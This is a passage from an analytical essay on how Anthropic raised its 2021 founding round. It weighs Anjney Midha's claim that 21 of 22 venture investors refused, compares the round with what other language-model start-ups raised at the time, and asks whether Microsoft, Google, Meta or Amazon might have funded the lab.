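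Eleven people might also have been too few. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* describes a discussion in which one participant compared work on models like GPT-3 to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills. The founders had done their best work inside an organisation that supplied those people.

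The case for investing depends almost entirely on the chance of an enormous success. At 5 per cent the investment looks excellent, but at 1 per cent the investor loses money on average. Nobody in early 2021 had good grounds for choosing between those two estimates. The papers could help only an investor who could judge them. Anj Midha, an early backer, has said that most of the venture capitalists approached did not know what GPT-3 was, according to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*.

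A cautious firm that understood the work could also have offered much less, such as $10 million or $20 million, and promised more if the founders showed on smaller models that they could train more cheaply than OpenAI. Venture firms often invest in stages like this when they can't yet test a central claim.

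## Did venture capital firms turn Anthropic down?

The most specific account of what venture firms told the founders comes from Anj Midha, who invested in Anthropic early with his own money and discussed it on a venture capital podcast in April 2026. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), the notes for that episode, says in its title that 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. According to Podcast Digest, Midha had introduced the founders to all 22, and most of those who refused asked "what's GPT-3?" The founders had hoped to raise $500 million but had to lower their target to about $100 million.

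A month later, Daniela Amodei put it more mildly in Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), saying that "AI was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing." The magazine adds that venture capitalists "weren't sold" on a company with no public product and no revenue.

She co-founded the company and probably knew who was refusing, but she was describing a general mood, and Forbes does not quote her about any particular firm. The claim that many firms heard about Anthropic and said no therefore rests mainly on Midha's account.

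### How reliable is Midha?

Midha could easily have arranged 22 introductions through his contacts. *Anjney Midha*, a profile by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he later worked, describes his earlier years as a partner at Kleiner Perkins, one of Silicon Valley's oldest venture firms, where he led the creation of its first dedicated seed fund. The profile also lists Anthropic among his personal investments. Anthropic did not name him as an investor in May 2021, so if he bought shares then, he was one of the unnamed "others".

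He also gains from the story, because an early investor looks more perceptive the more people said no. Midha now runs AMP, which supplies computing power to AI laboratories and invests in them, and he presents it as an improvement on ordinary venture capital. The Information's headline *Early Anthropic Investor Seeks VC Glory With Cash and Compute* shows how much his reputation depends on Anthropic. In Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, another interview from 2026, he said that his fund had put "a few hundred million dollars" into the company that year. He also argued that early hardship taught Anthropic to be efficient, while laboratories that raise too much money too soon become fragile, an argument that is more persuasive if there were 21 refusals rather than five.

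This doesn't mean he made the number up. Twenty-two people in his own industry could contradict it. He has also told the same basic story at least twice, though his repeating it adds little confirmation.

Hindsight seems to have made Midha's memories neater. He told Latent Space that coding had been Anthropic's top priority "from day one", because a model that could write software would speed up every other kind of computer work. But Dario Amodei has admitted that the founders had no idea how they would make money. Both could be true if coding was a research goal and not yet a business. Even so, investors in 2021 probably heard a vaguer plan than the one Midha now describes.

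He blames the investors. According to Podcast Digest, he said they relied on market maps, the charts of an industry that junior staff at venture firms draw up. In a second summary of the episode, on the website Video Highlight, he complains that they struggled to see what scaling could do, despite the evidence from the team behind GPT-3. He added in the Latent Space interview that venture capitalists like to put people in boxes and doubt that a researcher can run a company. These criticisms may be fair to some of the 21, but others may simply have been responding to a request for a very large sum from people who could not yet explain how they would earn it back.

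### Which round was he describing?

According to Podcast Digest, Midha credits two investors with rescuing the round: Sam Bankman-Fried, who understood machine learning, and Amazon, whose $4 billion exchange of computing power for shares was "the unlock". Neither investment fits the founding round. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists Bankman-Fried only in the April 2022 round, and Amazon announced its investment in September 2023, more than two years after the founding round. Either Midha or Podcast Digest treated several years of fundraising as one round.

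20VC's labels for funding rounds are unreliable. In July 2026, the podcast titled an interview with a partner at Menlo Ventures *Leading Anthropic's First Ever Round*, although Tallinn had led the first round.

The investors' reasons for refusing are a better clue to the date. Some asked what GPT-3 was, which hardly any technology investor would have done after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so those conversations probably took place in 2021 or early 2022. But Midha told Latent Space that other investors refused because they already owned part of OpenAI. That fits a later date better, because few venture firms had invested in OpenAI by early 2021. Khosla Ventures was the best-known exception. Midha's 22 introductions may therefore have spanned more than one round, in which case fewer than 21 firms refused to join the founding round.

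The $500 million target raises a similar doubt, because it is close to the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022. Forbes gives the target some support, reporting that the company was trying to raise "hundreds of millions of dollars" in 2021. But Forbes also compresses events. It writes that Dario Amodei "quickly drummed up $1.1 billion" from billionaires, which is almost exactly the total of the founding round and the $981.5 million that Forge records for a Series B in February 2023. If Forbes combined those rounds, the money took about two years to raise.

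If the founders did start by asking for $500 million, the early refusals are weaker evidence of how investors would have viewed the round they eventually closed. Investors in the founding round got about a fifth of the company for $124 million. To sell the same fifth for $500 million, the founders would have needed a post-money valuation of $2.5 billion. At the founding round's share price, raising $500 million would have meant selling about half the company. A sensible investor could have turned down both of those $500 million offers and still accepted the one Tallinn took. Midha doesn't say in his account whether anyone went back to the 21 with the smaller figure.

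### The firms themselves

Podcast Digest doesn't name the firms that refused or the one that agreed. It reports Midha's remark that "almost no venture firm" took part in the seed, as he calls the founding round, which is consistent with one firm buying a small stake. Innovation Endeavors, the firm that two databases list, is an unlikely candidate because its co-founder, Schmidt, already knew Dario Amodei and needed no introduction. The one firm may also have agreed in a later year. Forbes describes most traditional venture firms staying away in 2023 as well, with Spark Capital as the exception, and it would be easy to confuse the two accounts.

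*Investor Stories 477*, an episode of the podcast The Full Ratchet about missed opportunities, includes Anthropic among seven companies that its three guests passed on. The guests came from Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Premji Invest. The episode's description does not match guests to companies or give dates. Anthropic has raised money many times since 2021, so this confirms only that an investor turned it down at some point, not necessarily in 2021.

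Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful venture firms, first partnered with Anthropic in 2026, five years after the founding round, according to *Lauren Reeder*, the firm's profile of one of its investors. Sequoia may have refused to invest in 2021, but it may equally have heard nothing from the founders or lost out to Tallinn.

At least one large venture capital firm knew what GPT-3 was. In 2020, Andreessen Horowitz devoted a podcast episode, *16 Minutes on the News #37*, to how the model learned, how developers could use it and how existing technology companies might respond. That doesn't contradict Midha, since a partner who invested in payments companies could have missed his own firm's podcast. But it would help to know whether any of the 21 had followed the research.

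A refusal counts more against the founders if the investor understood the technology. Someone who has never heard of GPT-3 can't judge the team that built it, but someone who has read the papers and still declines has found the price too high or the business too doubtful. OpenAI's investors are an exception. They knew the technology but had already bet on it, so their refusals probably reflected loyalty or a conflict of interest more than doubt about the founders.

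Any firm that turned Anthropic down has good reason not to say so. VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. A year earlier, TBPN Digest's *VCs who missed the 2020–2025 frontier AI cohort are now being questioned* (2025) described venture firms struggling to explain to clients why they owned no part of Anthropic or OpenAI. The lack of public admissions is therefore weak evidence against Midha's account.

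A firm that had offered to lead the founding round and lost to Tallinn would have a reason to say so, because it could tell its clients that it had spotted Anthropic in 2021. No firm is publicly known to have made that claim. This slightly supports Midha's version, although a firm hoping to do business with Anthropic might prefer not to mention that it lost the round.

### Did the founders avoid venture capital?

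Tallinn, by contrast, thinks the founders could have raised venture money and chose not to. If he is right, the list of investors in the founding round reflects the founders' preferences and reveals little about who else would have funded them.

The founders' own statements only partly support this. Dario Amodei's memo at OpenAI does, because it put public good well ahead of the market, but his sister has described the plan in more commercial terms. In a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026), she said the founders chose to become a public benefit corporation because they wanted to use the legal form to tell people "we are going to be a commercial entity", and that they expected AI to create a lot of economic value but cared about doing it the right way. She said finding that form "took a while".

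She was speaking to business students five years later, when the company was clearly a commercial success, and she may have made the original plan sound more businesslike than it was. Still, founders who expected to run a commercial company had no principled reason to refuse commercial investors, and they accepted some within two years.

Midha's story also suggests that the founders weren't deliberately avoiding venture firms. If they had been, they probably wouldn't have let a friendly investor introduce them to 22 venture capitalists, or even half that many. But an introduction may be only an email and a short call, and some founders take such meetings just to find out what price they could get. They also may not have tried very hard if Tallinn had already promised a large sum, which is quite possible given how early he got in touch.

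The two explanations can also both be true. Suppose a venture capitalist likes the team but will invest only if he gets a board seat and the company has a product within a year, and the founders refuse. They could both truthfully say later that he passed on Anthropic and that the founders held out for investors who shared their aims.

The founders probably did approach venture firms and found most of them uninterested. They probably also preferred Tallinn and were unwilling to change their plans much to attract other investors. Daniela Amodei's statement is good evidence that the firms lacked interest. If the founders had kept venture capital out on principle, she could have told Forbes so, and that explanation would have been more flattering.

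### How much do 21 refusals prove?

Start-ups that go on to succeed often hear many refusals first. A founder needs only one investor to lead the round and a few to follow. Suppose Midha's numbers are exactly right, and every other venture firm also had a 1-in-22 chance of accepting, independently of the rest. If the founders had met 22 more firms, the chance that all of them would refuse is (21/22)^22, or about 36 per cent. On these assumptions, even after 21 refusals, the founders would have had about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one more investor.

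The 1-in-22 figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single acceptance. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in 22 attempts is consistent with a true rate between about 0.1 and 23 per cent. Another 22 meetings would almost certainly produce no acceptances at the bottom of that range and at least one at the top.

The calculation also overstates the founders' chances. Midha presumably began with the people he thought most likely to be interested, so the next 22 would have been less promising. If each had only a 1-in-44 chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept would fall to 40 per cent.

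More importantly, venture capitalists don't decide independently. They talk to one another, and many won't commit until they know who else is investing. Many were also busy with the same things in 2020 and 2021. TBPN Digest blames bets on financial technology and cryptocurrency for distracting generalist firms from AI, so if one firm ignored Anthropic because it was chasing payments companies, others probably did too. Twenty-two firms that follow each other closely might make only five separate decisions. If each decision had a 1 in 22 chance of being an acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 21 per cent.

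A firm that accepted might also have offered too little. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that $124 million was 6.5 times the average Series A, which puts the average at about $19 million. An investment of that size would have left the founders $105 million short, so they would have needed five or six more. They also needed a lead investor to set the price. If only one acceptance in three came from a firm able and willing to lead a round this large, the odds drop much further.

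| Assumption about 22 more firms | Chance of at least one useful acceptance |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1-in-22 chance | 64% |
| Each has an independent 1-in-44 chance | 40% |
| They amount to five separate decisions at 1 in 22 | 21% |
| Five separate decisions, and one acceptance in three could lead the round | 7% |

Nobody knows whether there were five separate decisions or fifteen, so the lower rows only illustrate how quickly the odds fall. They also leave out how imitation could have helped. If many of the 21 refused mainly because nobody else had committed, an offer from one respected firm might have changed several minds at once. The first acceptance would have been harder to get than the simple calculation implies, but the rest of the money might have followed quickly.

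All 22 were also contacts of Midha, who had worked in ordinary venture capital. A different go-between might have introduced the founders to hedge funds, or to other rich technologists like Schmidt who could read a paper on scaling laws themselves. They would have been better prospects than another 22 partners who did not know what GPT-3 was, and Midha's count is almost no evidence of how these other investors would have answered.

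## What were conventional investors paying for comparable teams?

Venture firms' investments in other companies that trained large, general-purpose language models give a rough idea of what they might have paid for a team like Anthropic's. At least six such start-ups raised money between late 2020 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of their founders came from Google or OpenAI, and several had helped to invent the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that GPT-3 uses. Anthropic's founders could probably have replaced Tallinn and his co-investors if venture firms were paying $100 million for such teams in early 2021, but it would have been much harder if the going rate was $25 million.

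| Date | Company | Sum | Lead investor | Founders' background | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | AI21 Labs | $25 million | Pitango First | Stanford professor, founder of Mobileye, start-up founder | Yes, one month old |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | OpenAI researchers behind GPT-3 | No |
| July 2021 | Aleph Alpha | €23 million (about $27 million) | Earlybird, Lakestar and UVC Partners | AI entrepreneur and a co-founder | No |
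| Summer 2021 | Cohere | $40 million | Index Ventures | Two Google Brain researchers and an engineer | Yes, with a few business partners |
| 2021 | OpenAI (existing shares) | Unknown | Unknown; buyers included Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz | Makers of GPT-3 | Yes |
| 2021 or 2022 | Character.AI | About $43 million | Unknown | Two Google chatbot researchers | No |
| February 2022 | Cohere | $125 million | Tiger Global | As above | Yes |
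| Early 2022 | Inflection AI | $225 million | Unknown; Greylock comes first in the company's list | Co-founders of DeepMind and LinkedIn, DeepMind researcher | No |
| April 2022 | Adept | $65 million | Greylock and Addition | Head of Google's large-model work, two inventors of the transformer | No |
| July 2022 | AI21 Labs | $64 million | Ahren | As above | Yes |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, announced in November 2020 that it had raised $34.5 million, but $9.5 million of that came from the year before, according to *AI21 Labs completes $25 million round led by Pitango* (Orbach, 2020). Data websites usually put Character.AI's first round at about $43 million, but they give no reliable date or lead investor.

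The Information reported that Sequoia, Tiger Global, Bedrock Capital and Andreessen Horowitz bought OpenAI shares from existing holders in 2021, at a price that valued the company at nearly $20 billion. Fortune (2023) dates the sale to 2022, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer* (2023) also gives 2021, with a lower valuation of $14 billion, which it attributes to the *Wall Street Journal*. The money went to the sellers, not into a funding round for OpenAI, so none of it paid for computers.

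### The largest venture round before mid-2021

AI21's $25 million round appears to be the largest that a venture firm led before mid-2021 in a company that trained its own general-purpose models. Pitango First, the early-stage fund of Israel's largest venture capital firm, led the round. AI21 had about 40 employees and had just released Wordtune, a program that rewrites sentences. Its founders also had business records that Anthropic's founders lacked. Yoav Shoham had sold two companies to Google, and Amnon Shashua had founded Mobileye, which Intel acquired (NoCamels, 2020). Even so, they raised only a fifth of what Anthropic raised six months later.

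A looser definition gives a larger figure, though still well short of $124 million. Cohere, a Toronto company, may just qualify, since it closed its $40 million round in the summer of 2021, according to BetaKit's *Cohere raises $40 million USD to make natural language processing more accessible*. In March 2021 the venture firm Addition led a $40 million round for Hugging Face, which mainly distributes models that other people have trained.

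Khosla Ventures is the strongest counterexample. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, has said that it put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, a year before the laboratory had GPT-3 or anything to sell. But OpenAI already had rich donors, and Microsoft invested in the same year, so Khosla didn't have to fund the laboratory alone. $50 million would also have covered only two fifths of Anthropic's founding round.

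### $100 million without a product

Cohere passed $100 million first, with a $125 million round that Fortune (2022) reported on 15 February 2022. By then it had a product on general release. BetaKit's *Cohere closes $125 million USD Series B round led by Tiger Global* reports the company's claim that its user base had grown by more than 800 per cent since the previous round. Tiger Global could examine Cohere's customers, which an investor in Anthropic could not have done in 2021.

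Inflection is the first possible case of a venture firm leading such a large round for a laboratory without a product. Inflection AI (2023) dates its first round of $225 million to early 2022 and its first product, a chatbot called Pi, to May 2023. The round was almost twice the size of Anthropic's, and Inflection was also a public benefit corporation. On its face, this suggests that conventional investors would fund a company like Anthropic before ChatGPT.

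Inflection's $225 million round is weaker evidence of what conventional investors would pay than it looks, because the company named ten investors without identifying a lead investor. The list began with Greylock and included Horizons Ventures and Dragoneer, but also Microsoft, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the musician will.i.am. When a regulatory filing revealed the round in May 2022, NBC Connecticut could not report the investors or the valuation. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the money came from venture firms.

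Greylock also knew Inflection's founders unusually well. One of them, Reid Hoffman, was a partner at the firm. In Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, Hoffman introduces his future co-founder as the firm's newest member and says they have known each other for more than ten years. Greylock was backing two of its own people, and Hoffman was a billionaire who could invest his own money. Anthropic's founders had no such position at any venture firm.

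If Greylock did not lead Inflection's round, the first clear cases of conventional investors leading a round for a comparable team came after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 General Catalyst and Spark Capital led a $350 million round for Adept, which had demonstrated its software but not released it. Three months later Lightspeed led a first round of €105 million for Mistral, a Paris company only a few weeks old. Conventional investors therefore first led such a round either in early 2022, less than a year after Anthropic's founding round, or in March 2023, almost two years after it.

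There was an older precedent outside language models. In 2017 the venture firm Data Collective led a $102 million round for Element AI, a Montreal company that was about eight months old and that ServiceNow later bought. A famous researcher and a large team were enough to raise that money. But any venture firm that remembered the deal in early 2021 probably also knew how badly it had ended for the investors.

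### What the firms thought they were buying

Index Ventures led Cohere's $40 million round. In *Cohere and the AI Hype Cycle*, the firm says it liked the founders' research record and their focus on "building a product company, not a research company". It contrasts Cohere with other companies of the time that were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could think as broadly as a person. Cohere wanted to sell businesses access to its models as soon as possible.

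By that standard Anthropic would have been a poor candidate, since it announced in the same year that it would concentrate on research. But Index wrote this in November 2023, when Cohere's main claim to be different was that it sold to businesses, so Index may remember its reasons as clearer than they were.

Greylock did not need Adept to have a finished product, but it wanted to know what the product would be. It gave its reasons for backing Adept on the day it announced the investment, so hindsight is less of a problem. In *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, Motamedi (2022) discussed AGI openly and described Adept as a "research and product lab", but he kept returning to the product, a program that would operate other software for its users and could, for example, submit an expense report. In July 2022 Adept told Fortune (2022) that it expected customers to have a first version within months.

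Aleph Alpha's investors seem to have worried less about this. The German company planned to sell access to models like GPT-3 but had not yet done so when it raised €23 million in July 2021. In UVC Partners' *Aleph Alpha secures €23 Million Series A funding* (2021), a partner at Earlybird talks about bringing AGI "into reality", and the head of Lakestar cites recent progress in large language models as a glimpse of what is coming. So two months after Anthropic's founding round, some ordinary venture firms believed in scaling and were willing to pay before there was a product. They also wanted a European alternative to American and Chinese models, which a San Francisco company could not offer.

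Despite their belief, they did not invest a large amount. UVC Partners says it typically invests €0.5 million to €5 million at first, and no more than €20 million in any one company. A firm of that size could have admired Anthropic and still been unable to lead its round.

### How alike were the teams?

Adept is the closest match. David Luan, its chief executive, had been head of engineering at OpenAI and had then led Google's large-model programme. His co-founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the transformer. The company had nine people and no product when two venture firms led its $65 million round, which was about half the size of Anthropic's eleven months earlier.

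The amount raised per employee is a crude measure of how far investors were paying for future work rather than an existing business. AI21 raised about $0.6 million per employee, Cohere $1 million in its 2021 round, Adept $7.2 million, and Anthropic, which had eleven people, $11.3 million. So by April 2022 venture firms were willing to give a tiny team money mainly for computers and future colleagues, though less per employee than Tallinn's group had given Anthropic.

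Anthropic's founders arguably had more to offer than any of these teams, including Adept's. They had led the work on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, whereas Cohere's founders had never run a project of that size. A venture firm that invested $40 million in Cohere might have invested more in Anthropic. The founders of AI21 and Inflection had more business experience, which mattered a lot to investors who could not judge the research.

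The sums also depend on how much the founders wanted to raise. Cohere's founders, for example, may have turned money away to keep more of their company. Each figure is therefore a minimum for what investors would have paid. But the table includes only teams that raised money. If a group had left Google in 2021, asked for $100 million and got nothing, it probably wouldn't have told anyone.

Anthropic's own round may have helped the later ones. After May 2021, an investor considering Adept or Inflection knew that a new laboratory with no product had already raised $124 million. Schmidt, for one, invested in both Anthropic and Inflection. We therefore can't treat the 2022 rounds simply as what would have happened if nobody had funded Anthropic, because some of them might have been smaller or come later.

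### The boom of 2021

Venture capital as a whole had plenty of money. The research firm CB Insights counted about $621 billion of investment in start-ups worldwide in 2021, more than twice the 2020 total, including 1,556 rounds of $100 million or more. Anthropic's $124 million was about 0.02 per cent of the year's total. Roughly a fifth of the money went to financial technology, one of the fields that TBPN Digest blames for distracting investors from AI.

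Most companies that raised $100 million had customers and sales, but investors made exceptions. In June 2021, days after Anthropic's announcement, the AI researcher Raquel Urtasun launched the self-driving company Waabi with 100 million Canadian dollars (about 80 million US dollars) in a round led by Khosla Ventures. Like Anthropic, Waabi had no product. But investors could estimate what a haulage firm might pay for a driverless lorry, while the use of a better language model was much less obvious.

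So the main shortage was of investors who believed in this kind of company, and the way venture firms organise their money made it worse. In a podcast interview, published in Chinese in Huxiu's *Anthropic 早期投资人深度访谈* (2026), Menlo Ventures partner Matt Murphy said that when his firm considered Anthropic in 2023, the price was too high for its early-stage fund. Its growth fund could not justify investing in a company without a product or revenue. Menlo made an exception to its rules to invest. Murphy also said that a main fund of $750 million could put at most $50 million to $100 million into one company.

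The price would have been a smaller obstacle in 2021, when investors valued Anthropic at around $600 million, but the size of the cheque would have been a problem for any fund like Menlo's. Several firms could have shared the round, as Aleph Alpha's investors did, and the largest firms had much bigger funds. A convinced firm could therefore have found a way to invest, though the size of the cheque gave firms that were only curious a respectable reason to decline.

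Investors kept funding language-model companies after the boom faded during 2022, which also suggests that belief in the technology mattered more than the supply of money. Adept raised its $65 million in April, and AI21 raised $64 million in July at a valuation of $664 million, according to The Times of Israel's *AI21 Labs, co-founded by Amnon Shashua, pulls in $64m*. By then investors had more reason to believe. Motamedi could point to both GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's program for writing software. Codex came out in the summer of 2021, too late for an investor who met Anthropic's founders that spring to consider it.

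### Did investors wait for ChatGPT?

The journalist Karen Hao argues more generally in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not "funnel unqualified sums into scaling" until after ChatGPT. She thinks OpenAI was an exception because of its billionaire founders, its ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money. If she is right, a group that had just left OpenAI should have struggled to find conventional investors, however good its research was.

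The smaller rounds, in which investors put ordinary amounts into unusual companies, mostly support her. AI21, Aleph Alpha and Cohere each raised $40 million or less in 2020 and 2021, and Character.AI apparently raised little more than that. Adept raised $65 million, but from a firm that cared a great deal about Adept's product.

Cohere's $125 million counts somewhat against Hao's claim. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the company was rapidly adding computing power to train its next generation of models, which is scaling. But Hao could fairly reply that this money was not "unqualified", since Cohere already had a growing business. Inflection is a stronger counterexample, because its backers put in $225 million at least six months before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the company released anything. Even if most of that money came from Hoffman, Gates and Microsoft, they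 were investors too, and Hao's claim is about investors in general.

Four well-known investment firms bought OpenAI shares in 2021 at a valuation of $14 billion, so they thought a laboratory built on scaling was worth at least that much. Anthropic's valuation of around $600 million was about 4 per cent of OpenAI's, which an investor might have thought cheap for a team that had led OpenAI's best-known work. However, OpenAI also had customers, the GPT-3 model and Microsoft's computers. The share sale was private and its month is unknown, so it may have come too late to influence anyone considering the founding round. The sale helps to explain Midha's recollection that some firms refused Anthropic because they already owned part of OpenAI, if those conversations took place late in 2021 or afterwards.

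Hao is right that the sums changed after ChatGPT. In June 2023 Inflection raised another $1.3 billion, nearly six times its first round, and was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips. Index says that ChatGPT also enabled Cohere to raise more money. Successful start-ups usually raise more in later rounds, though, so ChatGPT doesn't account for the whole increase. Even after ChatGPT, some of the largest sums came from technology companies and very rich individuals. Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Gates and Schmidt led Inflection's new round, and none of them is a venture firm.

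Her claim fits 2021 well but is too strong for 2022. The largest exception is the $580 million Anthropic raised in April 2022, though most of that came from Bankman-Fried, so it doesn't show what a conventional investor would have done.

### The billion-dollar first rounds of 2024 to 2026

Venture firms later invested far more in teams with similar records. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence in September 2024 from investors including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. The company had about ten employees and had promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than people. In July 2025 Andreessen Horowitz led a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had started earlier that year and which had not yet released a product. Murphy counts more than 70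 newer laboratories and says many have raised $1 billion in a Series A, followed by $2 billion or $3 billion in a Series B.

Murati's success in raising $2 billion without a product does not show that Amodei could have raised $124 million from conventional investors in 2021. Investors had learned a great deal in between, as the record of Andreessen Horowitz suggests. In 2021 the firm bought shares in OpenAI, which already had customers. In March 2023 it led a $150 million round for Character.AI, whose chatbots had been open to the public since the previous September. Synthedia's *Character AI Lands $150M in Cash and a Big Valuation* attributes that investment to strong growth in users. The firm led a very large round for a laboratory with nothing to show the public only after these two investments.

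By 2024, investors had also seen an AI company become as valuable as a tenfold return would require. They valued Safe Superintelligence at $5 billion, so a tenfold return would require a company worth $50 billion before any dilution, and investors had already valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion by early 2024. In 2021, an investor in Anthropic needed a company worth about $6 billion for the same return. That was about nine times the highest reported price for DeepMind, and more than any AI laboratory had ever sold for.

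Investors also stood to lose less if a start-up failed. During 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively, in deals that reportedly repaid the start-ups' investors. After these deals, a venture firm could expect to recover some of its money from a laboratory that had good researchers but a bad business. In early 2021 none of this had happened, and a recent example was Element AI, whose investors had fared worse.

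Investors' opinion of researchers had changed as well. Murphy said that ten or fifteen years ago hardly anyone in venture capital looked for them, because they usually weren't good entrepreneurs. He now considers them the core of a founding team. Anthropic's success is part of the reason for this change, so the later rounds are not independent evidence that its founders would have found money in 2021. The new prices may not be sound either. Murphy expects some remarkable acquisitions among the 70 laboratories, but he thinks most of them will end badly.

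## Would Google, Microsoft or Amazon have paid for the lab in 2021?

The largest technology companies could have afforded the founding round more easily than any venture firm. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $40 billion in profit in 2020, so $124 million was little more than a day's profit. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rented out the kind of computers Anthropic planned to spend much of its money on. But Google had its own researchers and Microsoft had OpenAI, so neither needed Anthropic to get a language model.

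### Microsoft had already chosen OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, eight times the size of Anthropic's founding round. This is the best evidence that a large company would pay for this kind of research, but Microsoft nearly did not invest.

The details come from a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. In August 2017, Sam Altman asked Microsoft for a huge amount of computing power to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused. In early 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that train AI models. Microsoft's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an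 immediate breakthrough.

Eighteen months later Microsoft paid the $1 billion, largely because Scott had changed his mind. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes a four-page email in which Scott wrote that he had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and become "very, very worried". Nadella agreed, but Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, researchers flew to Seattle that April to show Gates an enlarged version of GPT-2, and won him over just enough for the deal to go ahead. Dario Amodei had helped build GPT-2, so he had already helped persuade one technology company to pay for scaling.

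California Insider reported that Nadella told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft had taken the risk "when no one else was willing". He was defending his company in court, and he was exaggerating, since Khosla Ventures had also invested in OpenAI in 2019. But if he was right about the other technology companies, Microsoft's $1 billion investment shows what two of its executives wanted and is weak evidence of what Google or Amazon would have done.

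By the time Anthropic's founders needed money, Microsoft already had GPT-3, the model they were known for. In October 2020 Altman told Musk in a text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy to use in its own products, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to the model, although OpenAI could still sell access to it. The founders could only offer to build a similar model from scratch.

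The timing was also bad. GeekWire found that in March 2021, two months before Anthropic announced its founding round, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. Microsoft did not make this public until January 2023. It was willing to spend up to 16 times the founding round on language models that spring, but it committed the money to the company Anthropic's founders had left. During the negotiation in February, Altman had written to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". It would have been odd for Microsoft to then back the group that had just left OpenAI.

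Microsoft had one good reason to consider a second laboratory. Nadella testified that it had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. Within a year of Anthropic's founding round, Microsoft also joined the first round of Inflection, so it was evidently free to invest in another possible competitor to OpenAI. But Inflection's founders, unlike Anthropic's, had not recently left OpenAI after a quarrel, and Microsoft may have put in only a small sum. It might conceivably have bought a few Anthropic shares in 2021 if someone else had led the round. It eventually agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025.

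### Google had two laboratories of its own

Google owned both Google Brain, its in-house research group, and DeepMind. Google researchers had invented the transformer, and the company designed its own AI chips. On 18 May 2021, ten days before Anthropic announced the founding round, Google presented LaMDA, a large language model for conversation.

According to Hao, Google had all this but did not put it together. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool the computing power of its separate projects on language models and on models that handle both images and text, and to use it to train one giant model. Hao writes that Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". If Dean could not persuade his own company, eleven outsiders with the same idea would have had a hard time getting $124 million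 from it.

Hao makes Google sound more passive than it was. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. DeepMind had also moved more of its resources to language models after GPT-3, as Hao herself reports, though Google didn't merge its two laboratories until 2023. But this work doesn't suggest that Google was more likely to invest in Anthropic. If its leaders doubted scaling, they had no reason to fund the founders, and if they believed in it, they could ask their own researchers to do the work, as Gates had wanted Microsoft to do.

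### Meta and Amazon

Meta, then still called Facebook, was probably the least likely of the four to invest. Hao reports that its researchers asked for the resources to build large language models after GPT-3, but its leaders were not interested, so the researchers had to scrape together computing power themselves. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, thought scaling alone would soon reach its limits. Meta also had no cloud business, so it could not have earned its money back by renting computers to Anthropic. When Altman was raising money for OpenAI in 2015, he guessed in an email on The Verge's list that Mark Zuckerberg would not contribute because he already had a laboratory.

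Amazon had more to gain, because it ran the largest cloud business and had no laboratory as well known as Google's or OpenAI's. It had also been OpenAI's first cloud provider. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, which GeekWire found among the court documents, OpenAI got $50 million worth of computing from Amazon for $10 million. Later that year OpenAI moved to Microsoft, which had offered $50 million of computing over three years as a donation.

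A similar discount in 2021 would have saved Anthropic $40 million, about a third of the founding round, without the founders selling any shares. But it would not have paid salaries, and Amazon had wanted something in return. Altman complained to Musk about its terms, "especially on marketing commits". Microsoft's executives also hoped that an association with Altman and Musk would make its cloud better known. Few people outside AI research had heard of the Amodeis in 2021, so Anthropic would have been worth less as an advertisement. Amazon could well have offered them cheap computing, but it is much less likely to have offered $124 million.

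### The court record

Musk's lawsuit made public many private messages between technology executives, some of which might have shown whether Anthropic's founders approached a large company or were approached by one. The Verge's list of exhibits, which runs to 1 May 2026, contains no such approach. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the case was about what OpenAI owed Musk and the lawyers had little reason to include messages about a competitor's fundraising. Testimony also continued until mid-May, and later exhibits may contain relevant messages.

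### The corporate money that came later

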